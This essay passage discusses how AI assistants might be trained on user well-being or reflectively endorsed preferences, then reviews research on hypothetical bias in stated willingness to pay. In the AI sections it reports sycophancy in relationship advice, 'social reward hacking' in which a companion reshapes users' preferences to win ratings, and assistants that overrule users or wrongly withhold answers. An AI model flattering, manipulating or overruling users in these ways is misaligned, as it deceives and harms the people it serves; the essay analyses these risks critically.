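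Follow-up also intrudes on privacy. To learn whether advice about a marriage helped, a company has to ask about the marriage, perhaps months later, and link the answer to the conversation. Critics warn that this could encourage surveillance and that the answers would be sparse and biased. Anderson and colleagues accept much of this and ask for follow-up that is voluntary, collects as little data as possible and protects privacy. They add that companies already optimize for usage and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits.

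Solving one of these problems can make the other harder. Comparing averages requires only a short questionnaire and a record of which version each person used, but tracing an outcome to a particular reply requires storing the conversation with the outcome. Voluntary follow-up also shares a weakness with thumbs ratings, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. For example, someone whose marriage has just ended may not want to fill in a form about it.

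### Paternalism

The most common moral objection is that a company which trains for users' benefit will impose its own idea of a good life on them. The history of the PERMA-Profiler shows how many decisions go into defining a good life. Its developers gathered more than 700 possible questions, asked three experts in positive psychology to judge which were relevant, and dropped those on which the experts disagreed. Its five domains come from the psychologist Martin Seligman. Butler and Kern list several rival schemes, one of which has six domains, including autonomy, which PERMA lacks. Lehman and Ngo warn in The Gradient that optimizing a measure that omits autonomy could produce paternalistic systems that make people happy by reducing their control over their lives.

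Adding autonomy to the measure would help, but the company would still decide how much weight to give it. A different reply separates what is good for people from what others may do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalistic interference. Similarly, Kahneman and colleagues say their experiments undermine one argument against paternalism, that people generally know what is good for them. They find better arguments in the value of freedom and the risk that those with coercive power will abuse it. Those arguments apply to a company with a billion users even if its measure of well-being is excellent.

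Proponents usually answer the charge of paternalism by appealing to consent. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "consented guidance," in which users authorize a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition," in which someone else sets the goals. A user who wants an assistant that only follows instructions could have one. Anderson and colleagues also rely on choice. Their mode would have stated objectives, and users could leave it at any time. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because a company can influence people through its defaults and the names it gives each mode. For example, calling the modes "Growth" and "Basic" would favor the first.

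Consent works less well if people change their minds when the guidance becomes unpleasant. The entrepreneur, who wants criticism only while it is a week away, would turn the coaching mode on in advance and off when the criticism arrived, so she would not have it on the evening she needed it. She could agree in advance to a one-day delay on switching, which would hold her to her earlier choice but take away some of the freedom to override that makes the mode acceptable.

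## The case for training on what users would endorse on reflection

The entrepreneur who turns coaching on in advance and turns it off when the criticism arrives has made two conflicting choices. Advocates of reflective endorsement would follow the choice she would stand by after seeing the consequences and thinking about them. Her reaction in the first seconds after reading a reply would no longer be decisive, but she would still be the judge of what is good for her, so the company wouldn't have to rank pleasure against meaning on her behalf.

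### Informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known version of this idea in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He held that what is good for a person is ultimately decided by what that person wants. Since people sometimes want things by mistake, he distinguished the *manifest preferences* they show in their behavior from their *true preferences*, which are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state of mind to choose. Suppose an entrepreneur wants to leave her job to start a company, and thinks each delivery will cost her $3 when it will cost $6. Her manifest preference is to start the company, but her true preference may be to keep her job or raise her prices.

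Taken literally, this definition gives odd results. Someone who already knew the delivery arithmetic would not want it explained, but the actual entrepreneur badly needs the explanation. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by treating the informed self as an adviser who considers what the actual person should want, given everything that person doesn't know. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveler who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to choose clear fluids.

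Railton's version can give a different answer from both approval and measured benefit. The bookkeeping student would probably rather be given the break-even number, but she would do better on a later test if she had to work it out. An informed adviser would consider why she is taking the course. If she wants to keep her own accounts, she should probably practice. If she needs the certificate for a job that involves no bookkeeping, the adviser might just tell her the number is 400.

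### Gabriel's six targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could aim at. They differ as follows when applied to the lunch plan.

| Target | What the assistant would do | A weakness Gabriel identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write the slogan she asked for, exactly as worded | Literal obedience can defeat her purpose, as it did for King Midas |
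| Expressed intentions | Help her build the company she has in mind | She may be misinformed |
| Revealed preferences | Praise her, if she keeps returning for praise | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | Give the advice she would want if she knew her costs | Well-informed people can still want harmful things |
| Interests | Promote whatever is objectively good for her | What is good for her may be wrong or unfair to others |
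| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | People disagree about the values and about who should choose them |

Another weakness of revealed preferences, which Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is that people who have had little opportunity may learn to want little. An assistant that served only the wants it observed would then help keep them in those circumstances. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

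Gabriel also sees problems with informed preferences as a target. To identify them, a developer has to apply a "corrective lens" to what people actually choose, and that lens can't come from observation alone. He borrows David Hume's point that someone with full information and good reasoning could still have any aim, including harming themselves or someone else. He prefers moral principles that allow self-direction within limits. In his account, reflective endorsement is a test of whether people with different moral beliefs could accept those principles. A user might endorse the rules for assistants in general without anyone having to predict her considered opinion of each reply.

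A developer who uses values as a target also needs a definition of them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition as vague and hard to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use when making choices, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. A developer can ask users about these criteria. The entrepreneur might recall turning down a promotion because she wanted to work for herself, and the developer would learn more about her from that than from a thumbs-up.

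### When values themselves change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats informed preferences as a partial solution. The approach works when people's wants change only because they learn more, since they then have a stable preference to discover. But people's values also drift, and they sometimes change them on purpose, for instance by practicing an art form to come to appreciate it. Suppose the entrepreneur values independence at 30 and security at 40, knowing the same facts both times. Both preferences survive reflection, and neither is better informed. A developer could try averaging the preferences of her past, present and future selves, but would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

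Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore train general-purpose assistants to meet the ideal of a good assistant instead of treating preferences as the target. This assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, respects the values behind a request, and considers other people's interests. When a choice is hard, it helps the person choose without pretending to know which option is best. It would show the entrepreneur her delivery costs and stay neutral on whether a 30% chance of success is worth leaving her job for.

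Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this but call it something else. A paid rater who compares two replies is judging how well each meets a standard, such as truthfulness or harmlessness, rather than saying which she wants for herself. It therefore matters less that she has no stake in the outcome. But this approach also takes some authority away from the user, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to decide collectively what a good assistant is. They still give the user's preferences a large role, because the assistant must learn them to help the user well.

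### Reliance in Claude's constitution

Anthropic uses reflective endorsement in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible replies. The company wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

The constitution directs Claude not to optimize for engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people return because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that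 depending on Claude isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while caring that she has other good sources of it.

In Gabriel's terms, this mixes informed preferences with interests. The coding example depends on what the user wants, while the inference about dependence lets Claude consider her interests even if she has never mentioned them.

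Emotional support is the harder case. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) notes that researchers have a fairly clear threshold for overreliance on information, which is accepting an answer that is mistaken or would hurt the user. Emotional reliance has no such test, because someone would first have to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. The paper instead looks for patterns in conversations that suggest the reliance has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. These patterns are useful to developers because they can be observed, but a user could show one and still endorse her reliance.

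Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how Anthropic uses the constitution in training. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 25% of conversations where people sought relationship guidance. Anthropic studied how users in these conversations pushed back against Claude and built artificial scenarios from those patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. In tests that began with real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios, because many other things changed between the models. Users also took no part in the grading, so although the result shows that the model followed Anthropic's constitution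 more closely, it doesn't show whether users would endorse the advice.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, argues in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that a likable assistant also brings Anthropic engagement, attachment and revenue, and that the constitution doesn't explain how Anthropic will reconcile its commercial obligations with its ideals. A reflective standard is especially exposed to commercial pressure, because a company can check a thumbs-up rate against its records but has a lot of freedom in deciding what its users would think on reflection.

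### When the idealized user disagrees

An informed version of the entrepreneur might want something the actual one would reject. Suppose learning in detail how small food companies fail would make her too cautious to start any business, though she now values taking risks. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who really understood what every possible life would be like might be so changed that it is unclear why the original person should defer to her opinion.

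An advocate can respond by idealizing less. The developer would correct the entrepreneur's beliefs only about facts she herself considers relevant, such as the delivery cost, and leave her attitude to risk alone. This more modest position is close to the version of approval that allows for correcting false information, but it doesn't answer Gabriel's point about harmful aims. Someone who knows how gambling harms her may still want to gamble, and an advocate must then either accept her choice or appeal to something other than her endorsement.

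An assistant modeled on Railton's idealized self, which only gives advice, would warn the entrepreneur and leave the decision to her. Developers would have to train that restraint separately, because rewarding predicted endorsement alone would favor overruling her whenever the assistant predicted she would later be grateful.

### Guessing at reflection

Nobody has all the relevant facts or unlimited time to think, so a developer can't observe ideal reflection and has to guess its result, or have a model guess. Suppose 100 students ask for the answer to the bookkeeping exercise, and 20 of them would, on reflection, rather have worked it out. An assistant that classifies 80% of each group correctly withholds the answer from 16 of those 20, but also from 16 of the other 80. Half the students it refuses would have endorsed getting the answer. It makes 20 mistakes in total (the 16 wrong refusals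 and the 4 students it missed), as many as if it had given everyone the answer.

The assistant therefore has to predict quite accurately what users would endorse before acting on its predictions works better than doing what they ask, at least when users would stand by most of their requests. It can tolerate more false alarms if wrongly withholding an answer does less damage than wrongly giving one. It could also ask the student whether she wants the answer or a hint, which takes her a few seconds. Her reply would still be a preference of the moment, but it would address the right question.

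Developers can get closer to what users would endorse on reflection by helping them reflect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to lead users through a dialogue about their values, on the theory that people in an unfamiliar situation form their preferences as they think. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people once when they get a reply and again when its consequences are visible. Developers can also train on these later ratings. All these methods yield judgments from people who know somewhat more than before, which is less than Harsanyi required but is something developers can actually collect.

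Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the later judgment into a formal limit on what an assistant may do:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole history of the interaction, including what happened in the world and how the user's beliefs and preferences changed. θ_T stands for her preferences at the end. D measures her dissatisfaction when she looks back, and is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The assistant still tries to improve her well-being, but only in ways that keep D within ε, a tolerance the developer chooses. The assistant can't observe her well-being or her preferences directly, so it has to estimate both from what she says and does.

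### When the assistant changes the judge

The formula uses the user's preferences at the end, after the assistant has had the most time to influence them. Someone who has talked to a flattering companion every night for a year may sincerely endorse the conversations because they have changed what she wants.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes *social reward hacking*, in which an AI system uses social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions to get short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. Neither the system nor the user has to intend it. Standard training assumes that people's goals exist independently of the assistant and that their feedback shows whether it met them. In a long relationship, the assistant can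 affect both. The paper quotes the chief executive of Replika, a companion app, who asked how anyone could not fall in love with something that is always there and never criticizes.

They identify three conflicts that such a relationship creates within one person: between her present and future selves, between making her own choices and letting the system shape them, and between spending time with an AI and spending it with other people. Reflection can't simply resolve these conflicts, because the relationship also affects how she reflects.

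Judging an assistant by a user's earlier preferences would prevent it from winning their endorsement by changing what they want, but it would also count good changes as failures. Suppose that in January a user would rate a year of nightly conversations with a chatbot 3 out of 10, and that in December, looking back on that year, she rates it 8. The chatbot may have introduced her to philosophy, which she came to love, or it may have gradually persuaded her that her friends weren't worth the trouble. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which one happened.

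Requiring approval from both selves is safer but can leave the assistant with little to do. Kanwal and Tran discuss a strict rule of this kind, proposed by Micah Carroll and colleagues in 2024, which selects behavior only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences under consideration. Because inaction always meets this condition, Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend it. They also don't think an assistant can avoid influencing people anyway.

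Their alternative is to judge how the preferences changed. Besides later endorsement, they want limits on manipulation and on distorting the user's beliefs, and her short-term wants should stay reasonably consistent with her deeper commitments. The philosophy student could pass these tests while the user who lost her friends failed them. Kirk and colleagues likewise call for oversight that flags worrying patterns early and helps users notice dynamics they wouldn't endorse if they knew about them. For example, an assistant could tell a user that she had asked for reassurance about her partner 40 times that month and received it 38 times, then ask whether she wanted to continue like this.

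Such disclosure works best for people who haven't noticed what is happening. It may do little for those whose beliefs have already changed. Anthropic found that users who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favorably. Kirk and colleagues admit that separating legitimate changes in preference from undue influence is still hard in practice.

A developer could ask users to judge an assistant after taking a break from it. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized experiment conducted before the 2018 US elections, in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. After a month away, a user of an AI companion might see the relationship more clearly or might just miss it.

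## How far stated values exceed real payments

All three camps need to know how far they can trust what people say they value. Contingent valuation experiments measure the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay, though in dollars rather than ratings.

The method became controversial after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. The state paid for a survey that asked Americans what they would pay to avoid a similar spill. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, puts the total at about $3 billion, or around $30 for each of roughly 100 million U.S. households. A separate estimate put the value of lost recreation in Prince William Sound at $4 million. The survey figure was so much larger because it included *passive use value*, the value people place on a wild area they may never visit. Exxon settled for roughly $3 billion after seeing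 the survey results, so the settlement doesn't independently confirm them.

Exxon then held a conference on research it had sponsored, where the overall verdict was that the method was unreliable. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess the method. The panel concluded in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) that a careful survey could give a court a starting point for assessing damages. It recommended personal interviews, a yes-or-no vote on a stated price, reminders of what else the money could buy, and, where the design was open to doubt, the choice that gave the lower estimate. It also accepted that people overstate what they would pay, for private goods as well as public ones, and doubted that any mechanical correction was possible.

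### Promises and payments

In a typical experiment, researchers make one group a hypothetical offer and another group a real offer of the same good. They then divide the average stated amount by the average payment, and a ratio of 1 means no hypothetical bias. Some researchers make both offers to the same people instead.

In an experiment published in 2000, Brown and Taylor compared what students and other adults said they would give to protect sensitive rainforest land with what people actually gave. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a 2019 review by Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, lists the averages. Women stated $27.97 and paid $3.23, a ratio of 8.7. Men stated $72.22 and paid $6.14, a ratio of 11.8, the highest in the review.

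An earlier experiment on two Montana rivers suggests how such a gap can arise. Duffield and Patterson asked one sample whether they would contribute to keeping the rivers flowing for two rare species of fish, and gave another sample the chance to contribute immediately. According to Arrow and colleagues, people were much more likely to say they would give than to actually give. But those who gave real money gave about as much as the others had promised, so the survey mainly overstated how many people would give.

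The gap is smaller for ordinary groceries, and researchers can disagree about whether it exists. In 1987 Dickie and two colleagues compared survey answers about buying pints of strawberries with actual purchases and found that they matched. Other economists reanalyzed the data and concluded that the survey had overestimated demand, in one analysis by as much as 50% at some prices.

### Why the averages differ

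In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experiments in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies, and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about 3. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) reported a median ratio of stated to real value of only 1.35. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) found a factor of about 2 in a much larger collection. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of 21%.

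| Meta-analysis | Material | Stated value ÷ real payment |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies, 58 observations | Mean about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 observations | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 observations | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers, 159 comparisons | Simple mean 3.2, weighted mean 1.79 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies of consumer goods | Mean 1.21 |

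Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of average. Suppose five studies find ratios of stated value to real payment of 1.00, 1.20, 1.35, 1.45 and 10.00. The mean is 3 and the median is 1.35, but without the last study the mean would be 1.25. The real data have a similar shape. Among the ratios Murphy and colleagues collected, the ten highest average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54. The median describes a typical study better, but anyone relying on a single survey also has to consider that its ratio could be as high as those ten. Murphy and colleagues could not find what the ten had in common and warned against dismissing them as outliers.

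The meta-analyses also cover different studies. Murphy and colleagues started with 59 studies that reported both stated and real values and kept 28. They dropped studies of *willingness to accept*, the least a person would take to go without something, because there were too few to analyze. List and Gallet's data included two willingness-to-accept observations, both from one study, with ratios at least 17 times the average of the rest. That study also used an open question for stated values and a kind of auction for real ones, so the change of format may have caused part of the difference. Murphy and colleagues kept only studies that used the same format for both.

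More than a third of the observations in Atozou and colleagues' analysis come from surveys that already used some technique to reduce the bias. These observations have a mean ratio of 1.42, compared with 2.52 for the rest, so the overall mean of 2.11 is too low for an ordinary survey and too high for a corrected one.

Kanya and colleagues calculated two averages in their review. The simple mean, 3.2, counts each of 84 comparisons equally. The other average, 1.79, gives more weight to precise comparisons and leaves out 30 that didn't report enough statistics to be weighted. In other studies in the review, which recorded only the share of people who said yes, the odds of a yes were 2.37 times as high when no money was at stake. If 30% of people would really buy something, odds that much higher mean that about half say they would.

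The kind of good may matter too, but the evidence is inconsistent. In Kanya and colleagues' review, the mean ratio was 5.99 for environmental goods, 1.75 for health and 2.27 for everything else. The health figure is based on only nine comparisons, and most health studies asked about the hypothetical and real offers in different ways. Atozou and colleagues found almost equal medians for private goods (1.41) and public goods (1.39). Schmidt and Bijmolt's low figure comes from consumer goods alone, and the bias was greater for more valuable products and specialty goods.

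Murphy and colleagues also found that the overstatement grows with the amount stated, and considered this their firmest result. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because a survey that happens to get high answers will show both a large stated amount and a large ratio of stated to real payments.

### Absolute amounts and comparisons

Raters who compare an assistant's replies don't name a price, so a closer parallel may be the *choice experiment*, in which people choose between options that differ in several features and often in cost. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices of this kind with more realistic ones. Health studies often found negligible bias, consumer and transport studies usually found a significant amount, and environmental studies were mixed. In many studies, the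 hypothetical choices overstated how much people would pay in total, or how many would buy at all, but not how they traded one feature off against another. This fits the NOAA panel's remark that market researchers estimate relative demand better than absolute demand.

Comparisons between stated values can also be biased. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, points out that the bias in an average and the bias in a difference are separate quantities. Suppose people would really pay $10 for a plain product and $14 for one with an extra feature, but in a survey they state $14 for the plain one and $10 for the other. The average is $12 both times, so a standard test finds no hypothetical bias, yet the feature's measured effect has changed from +$4 to −$4. When Fitzgerald reanalyzed three experiments, the two biases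 sometimes had opposite signs.

### Why people overstate

Economists have several explanations for the gap but, as Murphy and colleagues complained, no comprehensive theory to connect them. The simplest explanation is that respondents don't have to pay the amount they state. Someone can promise $100 to prevent an oil spill without deciding what to give up for it, and the NOAA panel thought that people might well lower the figure if an interviewer asked them to decide. The problem grows with the number of causes, since a household that says it would pay $50 for each of 200 environmental programs has promised $10,000.

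People may also overstate their values because they want to please the interviewer or think well of themselves. Haghani and colleagues describe two experiments by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, one about contributions to a wildlife campaign and the other about a voucher with no moral significance. People overstated their values only for the wildlife.

Uncertainty could also explain the gap. Suppose 100 people each have a 60% chance of paying when the time comes, and all of them say they would pay because that is more likely than not. About 60 will pay, so the survey overstates the number of buyers by a factor of about 1.67 even though everyone answered sincerely.

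Other answers are strategic. If a charity asks whether people would donate to a new reserve, someone who wants the reserve has reason to say yes so that the charity starts a campaign, and then leave the donating to others. Similarly, someone asked about a new product can say yes to make the company more likely to sell it, then decide later whether to buy. Strategic answers can also be too low. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted in 1954 that people would pretend to have little interest in a public good so that others would pay for it.

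Finally, respondents may believe that the survey will change nothing, and so have no reason to think hard about it or to answer in any particular way.

### When a truthful answer is rational

Carson and Theodore Groves worked out in 2007 when a self-interested person should answer such a survey truthfully. In their theory a survey is *consequential* if people think the answers might affect a decision they care about. Suppose a government asks whether a household would accept a tax of t dollars for a plan that the household values at v dollars. If a yes raises the chance of the plan going ahead by Δ, the expected gain from saying yes is

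Δ × (v − t)

As long as a yes raises the plan's chance of adoption (Δ is above zero), yes is the better answer exactly when the plan is worth more to the household than the tax. If the plan is worth $30 and the tax is $50, a yes that raises the chance by one in a million has an expected cost of two thousandths of a cent. That cost is trivial, but it still makes the truthful answer, no, the better one. When Δ is zero, all answers are equally good and the theory makes no prediction.

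The result depends on two conditions. The government must be able to make people pay if the plan goes ahead, whatever they answered, and it must make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that doesn't affect later offers. A request for donations fails the first condition, because a yes can make the reserve more likely without committing anyone to pay. An open question such as "What is the most you would pay?" doesn't offer a fixed price, so people can name a huge figure to make a point without having to pay it. Pressing a thumbs-up button doesn't commit a user to pay anything either, so even a user who believes that the developer will act on her rating has no financial reason to hold back.

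The evidence partly supports the theory. In Kanya and colleagues' review, the mean ratio of stated value to real payment was 5.10 for surveys with an open question and 1.15 for the eight comparisons that used a referendum question. The ratio was higher for donations (4.53) than for fees (2.83), though donations often went to environmental causes, which had high ratios anyway. Atozou and colleagues found that the formats economists consider likely to elicit truthful answers lowered the ratio by roughly a quarter for public goods, but found no such reduction for private goods.

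Carson questions whether most of the experiments are relevant, because the researchers often tell one group repeatedly that its answers are purely hypothetical, whereas a good survey tells people that the government may act on their answers. He prefers to compare surveys with behavior outside the laboratory, such as how far people travel to fish at a lake or how much more they pay for a house with cleaner air. In 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the survey values averaged 89% of the values inferred from behavior. Murphy and colleagues regard this as a weaker test, since the values inferred from travel or house prices are themselves uncertain estimates. Carson also acknowledges publication bias. The published ratios cluster either near 1 or at very high values, which suggests that economists on both sides have found what they expected.

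### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People should usually be willing to pay more for more of something they want. Desvousges and colleagues tested this by asking people in a shopping mall what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. Some were told the measures would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 or 200,000. The average answer was about as high for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. Economists call this *insensitivity to scope*.

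Arrow and colleagues expected people to pay less for each additional bird, but found it hard to see how people with consistent preferences could place no value on the last 198,000. Critics of contingent valuation suggested that respondents were paying for a "warm glow," the satisfaction of having done something good, which is the same for any number of birds. The answers would then reflect approval of the program and be a poor measure of what its results were worth. Ratings of an assistant may have this weakness too, since a user could be equally pleased with advice that saves her $20 and advice that saves her $20,000.

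Carson objects that the questionnaire also described the share of the bird population at risk as "much less than 1%," "less than 1%" and "about 2%." He thinks a professional ecologist might also have valued the three programs alike. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in the same mall with shares of 1% and 10%, people offered considerably more for the larger one. Carson also found 30 tests in which separate groups put different values on different amounts of a good. In two large surveys with personal interviews, one on pollution off Los Angeles and one on a conservation zone in Australia, people valued the larger program almost twice as much as the smaller one.

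These results refute the claim that survey respondents always ignore scope, but they don't establish that the amounts are right, because answers can rise with the size of a program and still rise too little. Diamond and Hausman asked for a stricter test in *Contingent Valuation* (1994), in which the value of a whole must equal the value of one part plus the value of the other part to someone who already has the first. They knew of no survey that had passed. Carson replies that students also failed this test when the goods were coffee and pizza. His reply fairly defends surveys against the charge that they are worse than markets, but it also gives a reason to doubt market choices.

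### Hausman against Carson

By 2012 the economists had been arguing for two decades, and the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published both sides in one issue. Hausman argued against the surveys in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012). The OECD lists his three complaints as hypothetical bias, insensitivity to scope, and the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Hausman believes that many respondents have no stable preferences about such goods and are "inventing their answers on the fly." If so, no correction could recover their true values, because there would be none to recover. Until someone solves these problems, he would give the surveys zero weight in public decisions and rely instead on legislatures and on experts who work out the cost of repairing the damage.

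Carson answers that leaving a survey out of the analysis usually means valuing the public's loss at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Restoration costs have no direct connection to what people lost. He says the experts' method, taken to an extreme, would let someone destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and make up for it with prairie in Nebraska. He also expects a gap between what people would pay to keep something and what they would accept to give it up. Someone with $500 can pay at most $500 to save a lake but could reasonably refuse $5,000 to give it up. Researchers find similar gaps when people pay and receive real money.

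After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Carson led the economic part of the government's damage assessment, and Hausman edited a volume of research sponsored by Exxon. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), a reply to Hausman by other economists, argues that dismissing the method is unwarranted but concedes that the debate isn't over.

Part of the disagreement is about which surveys to judge the method by. Carson defends the best ones, and his evidence that careful design helps is fairly good. The *Exxon Valdez* questionnaire ran to 39 pages, with another 24 of maps, photographs and cards, and interviewers took people through it. Carson's defense doesn't cover quick, cheap surveys, which he expects to go wrong. A rating that a user gives in a second, with no price and no description of the consequences, is much more like those surveys. Hausman's worry that people invent their answers also seems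 more serious for an unfamiliar oil spill than for a letter to a landlord that the user has just read.

### What a real payment shows

All the experiments use real payment as the measure of true value. Murphy and colleagues explicitly assume that it is an unbiased measure of what people are willing to pay, but donations may be biased in either direction. Someone who values the rainforest at $50 might give $5 and count on other donors, so some of the men's ratio of 11.8 could come from payments that were too low. Haghani and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that people pay extra for a good cause because they are taking part in an experiment and want to see themselves as generous.

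A survey that correctly predicts what people will pay for something may not measure how much it would benefit them. Carson grants that people's choices can reflect mistakes, but says that economists must at some point decide whether to respect the tradeoffs people make when they have had a chance to think carefully. The ratios of stated to real payments don't help with that decision. Several of the health studies in Kanya and colleagues' review concerned insecticide-treated mosquito nets. Suppose a family says it would pay up to $2 for a net, and that is also the most it will pay when a seller comes to the door. The ratio is 1, so the survey predicted the payment correctly. But if the net costs $5, the family won't buy it, and a child may catch malaria that the net would have prevented.

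## Methods for correcting stated values

Economists' methods for correcting survey answers address only the statement–choice gap, so they would change nothing in the mosquito-net example. Some change the survey before people answer, and others adjust the answers afterwards. Both are forms of *calibration*, which means bringing stated values into line with a better measure.

### Cheap talk

Survey researchers use a "cheap talk" script to warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, suggest why, and ask them to answer as if the payment were real. In game theory, the term means conversation that commits nobody to anything.

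Cummings and Osborne (1996), in *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods*, tested such a script with votes on good causes. Participants first spent about an hour earning money in market experiments. Each group then voted in secret on whether everyone in the room would give $10 to a cause. If a majority voted yes in a real vote, everyone paid, including those who had voted no, while nobody paid in a hypothetical vote. Other groups heard the script, which lasted about five minutes, just before a hypothetical vote.

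| Share voting yes | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, after the script | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land conservation in Georgia | 42.6% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| Water-testing guide for Albuquerque | 46.4% | 34.5% | 29.7% |
| Costa Rican rainforest | 68.3% | 48.5% | 48.9% |
| Walking and cycling path in Atlanta | 21.6% | not tried | 24.5% |

The script brought the first three votes close to the real ones. Cummings and Osborne didn't try it on the path, where they found no bias, and they couldn't explain why that cause was different. The close match for the rainforest is partly luck, because only 33 people heard that script and the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. The script also gave people the results of earlier votes on the same cause, which nearly told them the answer. But a version without those figures worked about as well for the Albuquerque guide, with 33.9% voting yes.

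*Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (Taylor and Cummings, 1999) brought cheap talk to a wider audience, but later results were less impressive. Of the eight estimates counted in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* (Loomis, 2014), cheap talk eliminated the bias in three, reduced it in three, had no effect in one and over-corrected in one. Penn and Hu combined 67 studies in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019) and found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20% on average. A 20% cut would reduce an overstatement of 1.35 times to 1.08, but an overstatement of 3 times only to 2.4. The larger one would probably fall further in practice, since they also found that cheap talk works better where the bias is greater.

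*Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) reviewed 12 choice experiments that had tested a script and published its wording. Three found the script effective, four had mixed results and five found it ineffective. The scripts ran from 36 to 392 words, and the effective ones weren't consistently longer or shorter than the others. At least two of the five failures may have had no bias to remove. One concerned a local trail, like the path in Atlanta, and in the other people chose mandarin oranges in much the same way whether or not they had to pay. The three experiments that found the script effective compared hypothetical answers with and without it, so they showed that it lowered the answers but not that it made them correct.

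The script's effect can also wear off. In a study of policies to reduce algae in Lake Erie, people attended more to price in the choices they made right after hearing the script than in later ones. One remedy is to remind people before every choice that they can choose nothing. Haghani and colleagues describe a food experiment that compared hypothetical choices with real purchases. In that experiment, the repeated reminder reduced or removed the bias, depending on the product feature.

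### Oaths and rewards for truth

A researcher can also ask people to sign an oath. In a 2013 laboratory experiment by Jacquemet and colleagues, participants who swore on their honor to tell the truth throughout bid more sincerely in a hypothetical auction than people did with real money at stake. A later test with students also found that an oath removed the bias. The results from choice experiments are weaker. Haghani and colleagues found four that tried an oath, and in three of them stated values didn't change. Those three had no real payments for comparison, so the oath may have failed or there may have been no bias to remove. An oath also can't correct an honest mistake, such as when someone sincerely expects to donate next week but then doesn't.

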